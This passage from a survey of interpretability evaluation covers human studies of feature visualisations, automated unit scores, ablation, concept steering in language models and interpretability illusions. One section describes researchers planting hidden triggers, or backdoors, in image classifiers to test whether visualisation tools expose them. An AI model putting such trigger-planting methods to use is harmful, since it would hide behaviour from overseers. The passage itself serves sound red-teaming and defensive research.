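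*Sparks of Explainability* describes a similar test of newer visualisation methods, in which 174 people predicted the responses of output-layer units, with a control group that saw no visualisations. Both the visualisation method and the network affected how often people were right. Output units stand for classes with familiar names, so their responses are probably easier to predict than those of hidden units.

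*VITAL* (2025) tested its own visualisations with 58 people. Participants judged how well an image fitted a given word, judged how well it matched photographs that excite the same unit, or described it in their own words. The paper points out that the word reveals the answer in the first task and that the second encourages people to look for a visual match. The third task avoids both problems, and in it people described VITAL's images in words clearly closer to the right answer than the words they used for other methods' images. VITAL also did best in a choice test like the one above.

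### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

One argument for synthesising images is that they should show more clearly than photographs whether a unit responds to, say, a dog's whole face or only its eyes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by asking people to predict the effect of an intervention.

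The study used two copies of each of a set of photographs that strongly excite a GoogLeNet unit. In one copy, a 90-by-90-pixel square covered the place where it lowered the unit's activation most. In the other, the square covered the place where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. The study recruited 323 crowd workers, and each of the five conditions in the main experiment had 50 participants. The two first authors also took the test to estimate the best that people could do.

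| Reference images | Crowd workers | First authors |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except at the decisive patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Every kind of reference image helped, but the utility was only about 0.07, and synthesised images did no better than photographs. People who saw no reference images were still right 60 per cent of the time. They may have used simple rules that require no knowledge of the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible gives the right answer 63 per cent of the time, as does always choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied patch.

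The task may also have been too hard in many cases. In some photographs the two squares had similar effects on the activation, and people did better when the effects differed more. A square of fixed size may also cover only part of what the unit responds to, or cover other things as well. People may therefore have learned more about the units than their low scores suggest. Still, the scores show that synthesised images gave no special insight into causes, at least for this network and this kind of intervention.

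### Larger networks and harder choices

Units in larger networks might be easier to understand, since layers with more units have less need for superposition. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this by having people choose between two photographs for units from nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some networks had been trained on about one million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowd workers judged 767 randomly chosen units, with about 30 people judging each unit.

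With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Photographs were again more helpful than synthesised images. Training a network to resist adversarial examples made its synthesised images more useful, but still much less useful than photographs.

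In these tests, the two photographs came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. People can get such cases right with a poor idea of the unit. Take again the unit that responds strongly to poodles, half as strongly to other dogs and not at all to anything else. Suppose the weaker photograph is a random one without a dog, which shows another animal in a third of cases, and people guess when their idea of the unit does not favour either photograph. They would be right this often:

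| What the person thinks the unit detects | Poodle against a weak photograph | Another dog against a weak photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Poodles | 100% | 50% |
| Dogs | 100% | 100% |
| Animals | 83% | 83% |

If the photograph that activates the unit more strongly always shows a poodle, the test cannot distinguish people who think the unit detects poodles from people who think it detects dogs. Even people who think it detects animals will do well. A photograph that activates the unit less strongly can reveal who wrongly thinks it detects only poodles.

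Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder for two of the networks. They kept the same reference images but drew the stronger photograph from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and also chose a less extreme weaker photograph. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthesised images it was close to chance. Units that were easy in the original task were not reliably easy in the harder one. A good score on extreme photographs is therefore weak evidence that people understand how a unit behaves in general. This agrees with the proof by Geirhos and colleagues that a unit's extreme responses do not determine its other responses.

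Harder choices also involve smaller differences in activation, so accuracy should drop somewhat even among people who understand the unit quite well. In the poodle example, only a tenth of the photographs show dogs, so one at the 85th percentile has an activation of 0 and there is no right answer. Zimmermann and colleagues considered another objection, that strong and moderate activations might reflect different kinds of behaviour. They found no sign of this, as the distribution of activations had a single smooth peak.

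### Scoring units without participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000, so researchers have tried to predict people's choices automatically. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used a measure of image similarity to choose between the two photographs. The resulting choices matched people's fairly well for early layers of a ResNet-50, with an AUC of up to 0.71.

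Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed this idea into the Machine Interpretability Score. They used DreamSim, a similarity measure trained on people's judgements of images. For each of the two photographs q, they computed

D(q) = average similarity to the exciting references − average similarity to the least exciting references.

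If q₁ is the photograph that excites the unit more and q₀ the other, the predicted probability of a correct choice is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[D(q₁) − D(q₀)])),

where α determines how quickly a difference in similarity turns into confidence. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs. Suppose q₁ has a similarity of 0.6 to the exciting references and 0.2 to the others, and q₀ has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4. Then D(q₁) = 0.4 and D(q₀) = −0.1, and with α = 5 the probability is 0.92.

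The score agreed well with the human results from 2023, with a correlation of 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units. Even a perfect score could be expected to reach only about 0.82 across units, because each unit had only about 30 judgements. Zimmermann and colleagues then ran a stronger test, in which the predictions came before the human data. They used the score to select untested units in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, 42 with the highest values and 42 with the lowest in each. In an experiment with 236 people, the high-scoring units were clearly easier than random ones and the low-scoring units were clearly harder.

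They could then compare more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The average score per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Much of the difference between networks came from a minority of units with scores close to chance. Wider layers had higher scores on average. This would fit the idea that more units mean less superposition, but width may be correlated with other properties such as depth.

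Another set of automatic measures gives somewhat different results. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures, among other things, how clearly a unit's examples share a theme, and checks its measures against people's judgements. It reports that vision transformers and the smaller, less accurate convolutional networks usually scored worse. A network's apparent interpretability therefore depends partly on the measure used. The paper also warns that crowd workers often hurry to increase their hourly pay, so human scores may underestimate what careful people could do.

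Zimmermann and colleagues also followed one ResNet-50 through training. Its average score was above chance before training began, probably because many units with random weights respond to colours. The score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training data, then fell as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. The untrained network's score shows that people may be able to predict a unit's responses even when the unit has not learned any concept. A high score therefore does not show that a unit represents something the network has learned, or that the network uses it.

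### Getting the right answer by elimination

The 2023 comparison and the automated score rely on a choice between two photographs, with references from both ends of the unit's range. Three participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues had said that the least exciting references were important to their decisions. If those references all show corn and one of the two photographs does too, a person can choose the other without knowing what excites the unit.

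Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They repeated the task for two of the networks from 2023, but replaced the exciting references with images from the middle of the unit's range, which contain little or no information about what excites it. People should then have been right about half the time. They were right in 60.0 per cent of trials for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6 per cent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 participants), both significantly above chance.

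The two baselines differ by more than the networks' original scores, so subtracting them reverses the ranking. In 2023, people had been right 83 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32. After subtracting the baselines, Colin and colleagues put ResNet-50 at 23 points and ViT-B/32 at 27.

Another reasonable correction, besides subtraction, is to assume that people understand a share u of the trials and get the rest right at the baseline rate b, so that their accuracy is u + (1 − u)b. This gives u = 0.23/0.40 = 0.58 for ResNet-50 and u = 0.264/0.464 = 0.57 for ViT-B/32, which is nearly a tie. The control experiment is therefore better evidence that the original ranking was unreliable than that the reverse ranking is correct.

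Elimination can also raise the automated score. In the numerical example above, suppose both photographs have a similarity of 0.3 to the exciting references, so these references do not help tell them apart. The similarities to the least exciting references, 0.2 and 0.4, still give D(q₁) = 0.1 and D(q₀) = −0.1, and the predicted probability of a correct choice is 0.73. The score's close agreement with people's choices does not rule out this problem, because people could also choose by elimination.

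### Pointing and naming

Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tests that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong photograph. Participants saw a synthesised image of a feature, nine photographs that activate it and heatmaps showing where in each photograph it is active. In the first test, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the second, they described the feature in their own words. The features were directions found with sparse autoencoders in the last layers of six vision transformers. In total, 377 people passed the quality checks.

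The pointing score compares the clicked place with the rest of the photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m the share with a value below the average. The score is p/(2m) if p is below m, and 0.5 + (p − m)/(2(1 − m)) otherwise. A click on a place with average activation scores 0.5, and a click on the most active place scores 1. For the descriptions, one measure was how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were in meaning. The table gives each model's median, with pointing scores multiplied by 100:

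| Model | Trained on | Pointing | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 |

The last four are foundation models, which developers train on large amounts of data for use in many tasks. All four did worse than ViT-B, the model of the same size trained on class labels. The comparison may favour label-trained models, because Colin and colleagues chose the features that mattered most for classifying ImageNet photographs. People's confidence was a poor guide, since they were most confident about DINOv2's features, which came last in both columns.

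Accuracy on standard vision tasks did not significantly predict either result, though with six models only a very strong relation would be significant. The concentration of a feature's activity in a small part of the image was a better predictor, and had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the pointing score. Some of that correlation may come from using the same kind of heatmap to measure both. But agreement between descriptions, which is calculated without heatmaps, also rose with concentration (0.82).

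Random clicking cannot explain the advantage of concentrated features, because it would favour spread-out ones. A random click scores 0.75 − m/2 on average, which is 0.5 for a widely spread feature with m = 0.5 and 0.35 for a concentrated one with m = 0.8. But people do not click at random. They may guess that a feature is on the main object, a preference that gave above-chance results in the experiment with covered patches.

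### Captions with known reliability

Tests of prediction compare people's answers with the unit's measured activations, but they do not show whether an explanation correctly identifies what the whole network relies on. Kim and colleagues tested this for TCAV by training four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written in the image. A network could learn to use the photograph, the caption or both. In one version of the data, the caption always named the right class. In the others, they replaced some captions with random words. A noise level of 30 per cent meant that each caption had a 30 per cent chance of being replaced. They trained each network at a different noise level.

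To estimate which cue each network used, the researchers tested it on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network relied on the photograph. For each class, they then computed one CAV from the photographs and another from captions on images with the other pixels shuffled.

For cabs, the networks did well without captions at every noise level, and the TCAV score was higher for the photograph than for the caption. For cucumbers, the less reliable the captions had been in training, the better the network did without them and the higher the TCAV score for the photograph. TCAV therefore followed the estimated truth both when it stayed the same across networks and when it changed.

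The estimate is imperfect because a network that uses the captions may still classify images correctly without them. Suppose the photograph and the caption each add 1 to the right class's score, and the network recognises the class whenever the score is above 0.5. Removing the caption lowers the score from 2 to 1, so the network still gives the right answer. Judging by accuracy, we would conclude that the network relies only on the photograph, although half the original score came from the caption. The experiment is most convincing for cucumbers, where accuracy and the TCAV score changed together across several networks.

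Kim and colleagues used the same networks to test saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output for one image. They recruited 50 people online and used two types of map and two networks, one trained with fully reliable captions and one with random captions. For each class and type of map, each person saw four images with their maps, then rated how important the photograph and the caption were to the network. People identified the more important cue 52 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent. Each person made six judgements, for a total of 300. If all the judgements were independent, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, so 52 per cent is consistent with guessing.

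People were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In the network with reliable captions, they thought the caption was more important for cabs, although the accuracy test indicated the opposite.

This shows that these saliency maps did not help people answer the question, but the experiment did not compare them with TCAV on equal terms. TCAV produced a separate number for each of the two cues, whereas people had to work out the cues' importance from highlighted pixels. Kim and colleagues did not ask a second group to make the same judgements from TCAV scores. The experiment also gave TCAV the right two concepts to compare, which an analyst investigating an ordinary network may not know.

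### Planted triggers and known functions

To test whether people can find a cue without being told what it is, researchers can plant a trigger in a network. They train the network to choose a particular class whenever an image contains a particular pattern, such as a small sticker, whatever else the image shows. Ordinary photographs do not contain the pattern, so looking through them for those that activate a unit most strongly will probably not reveal it. Synthesised images could reveal it, because synthesis can produce patterns that appear in no collection of photographs.

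Casper and colleagues used this design in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted 12 triggers of three kinds, including patches and changes of style, in an image classifier and tested whether seven methods of synthesising images helped people identify them. They also tested 16 methods that highlight important pixels. Even when given images that contained a trigger, these methods often failed to highlight it, although this is much easier than finding an unknown trigger.

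Researchers know how a planted trigger affects the network's output, but not necessarily which units represent the trigger. The test can therefore show that a visualisation reveals the trigger without showing that a label for any hidden unit is correct. Identifying a trigger is also only part of repairing a network, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes measuring the repair separately, by how much an explanation raises the probability that people fix an error.

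The FIND benchmark, which Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in 2023, goes further by replacing the network with functions whose complete behaviour is known. Zimmermann and colleagues describe it as a test for tools that investigate networks on their own. The functions operate on numbers or text, and each comes with a correct description. A language model chooses inputs, receives the outputs and writes its own description. Schwettmann and colleagues found that language models often described a function's overall behaviour but missed local details. For example, a model might report that a function doubles its input but miss a short interval in which it always returns 0, because none of the chosen inputs fell inside that interval.

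The units in a trained network may be harder to describe than any of these functions. Someone wrote each benchmark function together with its correct description, whereas a polysemantic unit may have no short description. Researchers also choose triggers that people can recognise, and train the network to respond to them strongly and consistently. Ordinary training can produce weaker cues that depend on one another and have no familiar name. A method that misses a simple planted rule is unlikely to be reliable on such cues, but one that finds the rule may still fail on them.

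Benchmarks can also use quantities that a network needs for an ordinary task. *MIB* (2025) compares methods for finding known causal variables, which are intermediate quantities in a procedure that solves the task. Its results cast doubt on the usefulness of sparse autoencoders for finding these variables, although researchers often choose sparse autoencoders because their features look easier to interpret. However, a method can also fail to find a variable because the network solves the task by a procedure the researchers did not consider and never computes that variable.

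## Switching units off and shifting directions

Researchers test whether a network uses a unit by changing the unit's activation while the network runs and measuring how the output changes. In the cow classifiers, setting the grass unit B to zero lowers the score on meadows only if the classifier relies on grass. The result also depends on the replacement value and on which output the researchers measure.

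### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation removes a unit's influence by replacing its activation with a value that does not depend on the input. The simplest choice is zero. Mean ablation uses the unit's average over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its value on another input drawn at random. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares these with two others, the unit's value on a neutral input and a learned constant.

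Suppose one unit has an activation of 10 on a tenth of all photographs and 0 on the rest, and the next layer treats any value above 0.5 as a detection. A second unit's activation always lies between 9 and 11, and the next layer subtracts 10 from it.

| Replacement | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, its most common value | 0, far outside its range |
| Mean | 1, which never occurs naturally | 10, a typical value |
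| Resampled | 0 or 10 | Between 9 and 11 |

Mean ablation of the first unit produces a detection in every photograph. Zero ablation of the second unit sends −10 to a layer that normally receives values between −1 and 1. Both can damage the output, even if the task doesn't require the unit's information, because they introduce values that never occurred in training. Resampling uses values that do occur, but the new value may not fit the other activations on the same photograph.

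Replacing the unit's activation with a learned constant addresses the problem directly. *MIB* starts from the unit's mean activation and adjusts the constant by gradient descent to keep the model's error on the task as low as possible. Any remaining damage to performance is better evidence that the model needed the information.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared zero and mean ablation in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Mean ablation did clearly more damage, which can happen with units like the first one in the table, so they used zero ablation in their other experiments.

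### The dispute over selective units

Morcos and colleagues tested whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured each unit's class selectivity as in the butterfly example, taking the difference between its average activation for its preferred class and its average for all other classes, then dividing by the sum of the two averages. This index ranges from 0, if the unit responds equally to every class, to 1, if it responds to only one. They then removed units one at a time and measured the change in the network's overall error.

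In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage, though the negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units were again no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or synthesising the images that excite them most, may be misleading. They had measured selectivity for classes and could not say whether the result also held for features such as textures or parts.

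Removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing the overall error. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured accuracy separately for each class in an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Removing one unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent for youth hostels and 15 per cent for bedrooms. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 per cent. Such drops are hard to see in the overall figure because a drop of 23 percentage points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points.

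More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, when switched off individually, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 percentage points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the effect somewhat, but each class had 200 test photographs, so a drop of 10 percentage points means 20 more errors. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that switching off selective units damages overall accuracy less than switching off other units, but found that it does more damage to the class most affected. A unit's IoU with a labelled concept predicted this damage less well than its class selectivity did, which they attribute to concepts such as beds being useful for recognising several classes.

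*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units were important for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended the test to groups of units in a VGG-16 scene classifier, which has 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each class, they ranked these units by how much removing each one reduced its accuracy on the training images, then removed groups and measured the effect on held-out images. They measured accuracy for each class with a balanced test of that class against all the others, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

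| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The ski resort class is typical. Averaged over all classes, removing the 20 most important units reduced single-class accuracy to 53.0 per cent, whereas removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. This layer therefore contributes to recognising a class mostly through a few units.

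Network dissection had labelled the four most important units for ski resorts as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues chose these units by how much switching them off harmed the network's recognition of ski resorts, so a unit labelled "snow" might matter because it also responds to something else on ski slopes. Adversarial examples provided related evidence. When an attack changed the network's answer from "ski resort" to "bedroom", the activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell, and those of units for beds and sofas rose. Across 1,000 such attacks, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class and the new one.

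### Training networks without selective units

If several units carry the same information, removing one of them may have no effect. Ablation also concerns a network that has already learned to rely on the unit, so it cannot show whether networks need selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding selectivity to the training objective. Their networks minimised

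classification error − α × average selectivity,

so a negative α discouraged selective units and a positive α encouraged them.

In a ResNet-18 trained on 200 classes of small photographs, ordinary training gave an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6 per cent. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6 per cent, and even at 0.12 accuracy was no worse than with ordinary training. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and at a high strength the ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25 per cent.

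Selectivity might have moved from single units to other directions, as in the cow classifier with units P and Q. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sums of units. These sums also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. Some selectivity may therefore have survived in directions in the layers near the output.

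These experiments show that a network can do well without selective units, but a network trained in the ordinary way may still depend on the ones it has. The AlexNet without its bed unit made many more mistakes on bedrooms, although another network might have learned to recognise bedrooms differently. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) therefore goes further than the experiments allow when it concludes that class selectivity in single neurons may be a red herring. Morcos and his colleagues measured the average over all classes, while Zhou and his colleagues looked at each class, so their results are compatible.

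### Removing trees and inserting doors

In a classifier, an ablated tree unit can only change the scores for scenes. In an image generator, the tree itself can disappear. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to turn random numbers into images that a second network cannot tell from photographs. They labelled the generator's units by network dissection, using a segmentation model to mark the objects in the finished images. They then forced sets of units to zero or to a fixed high value and measured the average causal effect,

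δ = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)],

where E is the average over images and positions, and s indicates whether the object appears at a position. The images x_on and x_off come from the same random numbers, with the chosen units forced on and off.

The 2020 study removed the 20 units that best matched trees from a generator of church scenes. Over 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent, while buildings remained. Where a tree had hidden part of a building, the generator filled in walls and windows. This tests the label more directly than the ski-resort experiment, because the researchers chose the units for their match with trees and then saw tree cover fall. But almost half the tree area remained, so other units must also contribute.

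Forcing 20 door units on at one position usually produced a door if the position was on a building, especially where there was already a window. The door's size and style suited the building. The same change in the sky or on a tree produced almost nothing, so later layers can cancel a unit's effect when the surroundings do not fit. Testing the door units only in the sky would have led an analyst to conclude that they do not produce doors.

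Some objects were also harder to remove than others. In generated conference rooms, switching off 20 units for people, curtains or windows removed most of those objects' pixels, but doing the same for tables and chairs only made them smaller or fewer. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned to produce chairs as an essential part of a conference room.

They also used ablation to repair a generator. In about ten minutes, a person looking at the ten images that activated each unit most strongly could find 20 of 512 units associated with visible flaws. Switching these off lowered a standard measure of the distance between generated images and photographs from 43.16 to 27.14, whereas switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired images more realistic than the originals 72.4 per cent of the time.

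### Small steps and large changes

An intervention can also move the activations along a concept direction. TCAV calculates the effect of an extremely small step, which may differ greatly from that of a large one. Suppose a is the activation along a concept direction and the class score is max(0, a − 1). At a = 0.5, the score and its derivative are both 0, so TCAV shows no sensitivity, but adding 2 to a raises the score to 1.5. If the score is instead min(a, 1), the derivative at a = 0.5 is 1. Adding 2 to a then raises the score by only 0.5, rather than the 2 predicted from the derivative, because the score cannot exceed 1.

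For max(0, a − 1), setting a to 0 would also change nothing. The derivative and the ablation correctly show that neither a small change in a nor its removal affects the score on this photograph. The larger step shows that the network would respond if the concept were stronger.

### Changing the concept in the image

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) objects that TCAV can confuse concepts that often occur together, such as cars and roads, and proposes changing the concept in the input instead. It defines the causal concept effect as

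CaCE = E[f(x | do(c = 1))] − E[f(x | do(c = 0))],

where f is the classifier's output, and do(c = 1) and do(c = 0) mean adding and removing the concept while leaving everything else as it is.

The cow photographs show how a causal effect differs from a simple difference in averages. Half the photographs in the earlier collection show cows, mostly on meadows, so the score 2A averages 6.4 higher with grass than without it. If the researchers could give every photograph first a meadow background and then a beach background, the average would be 4 both times, so the causal effect of grass is 0. For the score 2A + B, the simple difference is 9.4 and the causal effect is 3.

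*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes TCAV as measuring only an association between concept and prediction, whereas CaCE measures a causal relationship. TCAV's derivative describes how the network responds to a change in its activations, but the association arises earlier, when the vector is learned from pictures.

Estimating CaCE requires pictures that differ only in the concept. Researchers can produce them in an environment where they control what each image contains, or train a generative model that takes the concept as an input. A generator trained on the cow photographs might also blur the cow when it removes the meadow, and the estimate would then include the effect of the blurring. CaCE also treats the classifier as a whole, so it can show that grass matters but not which units or directions represent it.

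### Steering language models

In language models, researchers often test a direction by steering, which means adding it to the activations while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the list of activations for a token, v is the direction and α is the strength. If v represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the text should turn to the bridge. Too small an α has no visible effect, while too large an α can make the text repetitive or incoherent.

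*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of finding directions with each other and with ordinary ways of controlling a model. The comparison used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from written descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. Methods that learn from labels received 144 short texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. A second language model rated the steered replies from 0 to 2 on how well they included the concept, how well they followed the user's instruction and how fluent they were.

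The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. A reply that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores 0. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the strength using half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. Among the methods that act on activations, only ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detection and steering, was competitive. The difference of means did better than sparse-autoencoder features at both steering and detecting concepts in text, and was among the best methods for detection.

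Wu and colleagues relied on existing feature descriptions, so some features may have steered badly because their descriptions were wrong. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this by relabelling features in Gemma-2-9B with posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag posts with labels such as "baseball". They matched features to tags using an adjusted F1 score, based on how often each feature was active in posts with and without the tag. They also used a separate score to discard features predicted to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

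The selected features steered almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. Even features that Jørgensen and Hansen selected only by their match with the tags were surprisingly good at steering text towards the labelled concept. The comparison with AxBench is uneven, because the concepts were different and Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the most promising features. Still, it suggests that much of the earlier gap came from choosing or describing features badly.

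They also point out that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Prompting matters to someone who wants the model to write about baseball, but its success reveals little about what a direction represents. A steered text about baseball is more relevant evidence, because it shows that later layers produce words about baseball when the direction is added. It doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction when it writes about baseball, particularly as both studies chose the steering strengths that earned the best ratings.

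### Waking a dormant pathway

An intervention can make a network appear to use information that it ignores. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen when the component of the activations along one direction is copied from one run into another. Adding a third unit to the cow classifier is enough to produce the effect. Unit A responds to cows and unit B to grass, as before, while the new unit D is 0 on every photograph. The score is 2A + D, so the output does not depend on B but would change if D did.

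Suppose researchers copy activations from a photograph of an empty meadow, where B is 3, into the run on an empty beach, where all three units are 0:

| What they copy | A | B | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The component along (B + D)/√2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The direction in the last row has a value of 3/√2 on the meadow, all of it from B. Copying that value spreads it equally over B and D, and D then raises the score. An analyst who saw only this result would conclude that the classifier uses grass. A method that searches for the direction with the largest effect is likely to choose such a combination, because it includes both the information about grass in B and the effect of D on the score.

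Makelov and colleagues reported directions of this kind in language models when the models completed a sentence with the right name or recalled facts. They proposed splitting a direction into a part that cannot affect the output and the rest. If removing the first part eliminates the effect, as it does here when only D remains, the intervention may have activated a dormant pathway.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can also include intuitive and desirable explanations, so the proposed test could reject a good explanation. They attributed the reported cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The reply disputes how to define and detect the problem, but the arithmetic in the table doesn't depend on the definition.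 Copying B and D separately exposes the problem here, as does checking whether D ever reaches 1.5 on a real photograph.

### From possible effects to ordinary use

A successful intervention shows that the output responds to a particular change on the inputs tested. If that change never occurs naturally, the response may play no part in the network's ordinary predictions. For example, if a score is max(0, a − 1), where a is a unit's activation, adding 2 to a raises the score whenever a is above −1. But if a never exceeds 0.8 on real photographs, it never affects an ordinary prediction.

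Evidence that a network ordinarily uses a concept is stronger when the new activations come from other real inputs and the output changes as the concept predicts. Removing the concept's activation should also change the output on inputs where the concept is present. Even then, other information in the same activations may cause the effect, as with the tokens copied in the counting transformer.

An ablation that has no effect is also ambiguous. Suppose units U and V both activate at 4 on cows and 0 on everything else, and the cow score is max(U, V). Setting either unit alone to zero leaves the score at 4, while setting both to zero reduces it to 0. Ablating the units one at a time would suggest that neither contributes to the cow score, although the score comes entirely from these two units.

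## Single units compared with other directions

The cow score is max(U, V) and every cow lies at (4, 4), so ablating either unit alone leaves the score at 4 and hides its dependence on them. Ablating the direction (1, 1)/√2, which passes through (4, 4), reveals the dependence because both units fall to zero and so does the score. A direction can therefore be a better thing to ablate than a unit, and it may also be a better thing to label. Network dissection and written descriptions usually start from units because units are easy to list, but that choice makes sense only if units match concepts better than other directions in the layer do.

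### Random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single units with random directions in a layer's activation space. They looked at the held-out images that most activated each unit, and at those with the highest v · f(x) for each random vector v, where f(x) is the layer's activation vector for image x. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top images for both units and random directions also appeared to share features. They concluded that the activation space as a whole contains the semantic information, and that the directions corresponding to single units have no special status.

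They judged the images by eye, without a score or a blind comparison, and looked only at the top images. A direction can mix concepts even when its top images look coherent. In the cow classifier with units A (cows) and B (grass), the direction (0.71, 0.71) has a value of about 4.9 for a cow on a meadow, 2.8 for a cow on a beach and 2.1 for an empty meadow. Its top images would all show cows on meadows, but lower-ranked images would include cows without grass and grass without cows.

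### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues tested the claim by counting concept detectors before and after replacing the units with random directions. The number should stay about the same if most directions match concepts, and fall if training aligns concepts with single units.

They used the 256 units of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They drew a random orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates the activation space without changing lengths or angles, and replaced the activations f(x) with r = Qf(x). If g is the rest of the network, then g(Qᵀr) = g(f(x)), so multiplying by Qᵀ before the next layer leaves every output as it was. With two units, for example, Q could compute

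r₁ = 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ and r₂ = −0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂.

Activations of (5, 0) become (4, −3). The next layer recovers a₁ = 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × (−3) = 5 and a₂ = 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0.

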